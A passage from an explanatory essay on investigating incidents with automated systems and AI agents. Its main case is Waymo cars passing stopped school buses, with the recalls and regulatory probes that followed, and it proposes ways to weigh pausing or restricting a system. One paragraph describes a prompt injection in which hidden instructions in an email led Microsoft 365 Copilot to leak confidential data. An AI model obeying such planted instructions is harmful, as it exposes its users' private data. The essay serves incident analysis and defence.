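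The Atlanta report also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's assistant police chief said bus drivers hadn't reported any Waymo cars, but the videos showed a series of illegal passes.

Waymo's engineers had meanwhile found a cause, which the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on. The features predated the release but caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions.

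On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a correction, which reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, Austin ISD wrote to the company that it had counted 19 passes since the school year began. The district's lawyers stated in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five of them happened after Waymo's 5 November letter about the update. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

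Waymo refused. On 5 December it announced a recall but said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that in the same announcement Waymo cited its fleet average of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

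That month the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in a parking lot. A district official told School Transportation News that Waymo vehicles illegally passed school buses two or three more times after the test, bringing the total to 24 by mid-January (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives preliminary findings on a Waymo car that passed a school bus on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four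 of them before the Waymo car did.

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Neither agency had determined what caused the later passes.

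### What the later passes show

The fleet's injury record couldn't have revealed this problem. None of the passes caused a collision, so Waymo's crash rate would have been the same without them. The first 100 million miles couldn't have revealed it either, because the cars drove them before the August release. Before the cause of the later passes was known, Koopman argued that if the behaviour was new, earlier miles with different software hadn't predicted how the cars would behave around school buses.

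The passes after 17 November show that Waymo hadn't solved the whole problem when it said the update was complete, but the repair of the August fault may still have worked. On 12 January, for instance, the car stopped and requested help, and a person gave it the wrong answer. Correcting the car's predictions wouldn't prevent that. The passes between 5 and 17 November are harder to interpret because some cars hadn't yet received the update.

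Even if Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses less often than human drivers do, that wouldn't explain why the passes continued after the correction. Human drivers do pass school buses too, and cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Axios reported that Waymo considered its updated cars better than human drivers in this respect, while Koopman roughly estimated that the cars were perhaps ten times worse. The comparison depends on how many stopped buses the cars encounter, which NHTSA asked Waymo to state for every vehicle.

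It also takes time to show that a correction has worked. Austin counted about 1.5 passes a week before the update was complete. By the rule of three, two weeks without a pass would be good evidence of an improvement, but only if the cars met as many buses as before, which they wouldn't during school holidays. Showing that the rate had fallen to at most one pass every ten weeks would take about 30 school weeks without a pass.

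Waymo's report of no citations since March is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays. A lack of citations also means less in cities whose buses have no cameras. Koopman says that reports in Atlanta depended on someone seeing the car.

### Who holds the evidence about an AI agent

An outside investigator could learn little about the Waymo passes from news reports. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, the exact software version, any exchange with remote assistants, and the paths the software had predicted for other road users. It also asked what Waymo had changed and whether the company had taken any cars off the road. Refusing to answer can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

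Investigators of AI agents need similar records but often can't demand them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

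One incident can involve all three. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal confidential data, a flaw Microsoft has since fixed. The email was a contextual factor, and the software's failure to filter it was a system factor. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To investigate which happened, outsiders would need the logs and the model's written reasoning, and that reasoning might not reflect how the model actually reached its decision.

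| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs and written reasoning | The developer or the organisation running the agent | What the agent received and what it did with it |
| Model version, settings and change logs | The developer | Whether a recent update introduced the problem |
| Records of the tools the agent used | The organisation running the agent, or the tool's provider | Whether a tool failed or returned bad information |
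| Permissions and account settings | The user | What the agent was able to reach |

Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact model version and descriptions of the tools, with sensitive logs redacted. Developers would keep the complete logs and show them to investigators on request.

Privacy concerns and storage costs limit how long companies keep logs. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' logs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Under a 30-day policy, the log of Ana's refusal would have disappeared on 22 April, six weeks before her eviction. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious. A benefits agency should keep them at least until the deadline for appeals has passed and any appeal is over.

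Public incident databases can't replace an investigation, because they rely mainly on news stories and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues cite the example of a car that has two accidents, one after braking unexpectedly and one after misreading a stop sign. A database might record both as collisions with similar injuries, although their causes need different fixes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes analyzing one incident from looking for patterns across many, and describes incident analysis in AI safety as being at an early stage. It mentions work that uses language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. These inferences can suggest what to check, but they can't make up for missing logs.

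Some researchers are trying to automate the response to incidents. *AIR* (2026) tests a system that detects an incident while an agent is working, contains it, repairs what it can and writes a rule to prevent the same incident in later runs. The tests covered agents that write code, operate computers or act in a physical setting, and some of the incidents were irreversible. Such a rule is useful, but someone still has to find out why the agent acted as it did, because the same cause may lead to an incident the rule doesn't cover.

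### Pause, restriction, fix or record

An organisation's response to one event should depend mainly on how bad a repeat could be, how soon it might happen, and whether a limited restriction would prevent it.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event and watch for others | The harm was small or easy to reverse, and there is no sign of a mechanism | One employer sends one notice late |
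| Fix the system while it runs | The mechanism is known, and staff can catch or reverse further errors | Software misreads the pensions of 50 people a year |
| Restrict the system | A repeat could do serious harm, but only in conditions that the operator can identify | A car drives into floodwater |
| Pause the system | A repeat could do serious harm, and no smaller restriction would reliably prevent it | An aircraft's control software can cause a crash on any flight |

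Waymo acted after a single event, without waiting for a second one or for an estimate of how often this happened. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. That day the company limited where and when its cars could drive if there was a risk of such flooding. It decided on a recall four days later, while it was still developing a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

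Restrictions can also end too early or be too narrow. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software might let them enter closed construction zones on freeways, and it restricted freeway driving in the meantime, according to NHTSA. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo's cars off freeways altogether in November after new encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

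The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of waiting for a fix. After one crashed in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the control software. The regulator told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. A second plane crashed less than five months later, bringing the total deaths to 346, and regulators around the world then grounded the fleet. An average over several decades can't predict when the next crash will come, though the regulator's estimate had seemed to leave time for a repair.

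A pause can also cause harm, so a good overall record should count when deciding how much to restrict the system. In a comment on Koopman's article, a reader argued that it may be worth accepting some rare failures if driverless cars prevent many more deaths and injuries. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoid about three injury crashes per million miles. If a pause moved 100,000 miles of trips to human drivers, it would cause about 0.3 extra injury crashes, assuming those trips were typical. That is a reason to choose the smallest restriction that works, but it doesn't justify having no restriction.

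The Austin district wanted Waymo to stop operating for more than eight hours on every school day. Koopman mentions smaller measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Waymo's refusal to stop operating was easier to defend in November, when the update had just reached every car. After the passes in January, it should at least have adopted one of the smaller measures until it could show the problem was gone.

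Ana's agency has an easier choice. It can keep paying the claims the model grants and send its refusals to staff whenever an employer's notice is missing or unreadable. Those claimants may wait a few days longer for a decision, and the agency can lift the restriction once the new software passes the test the investigators set.
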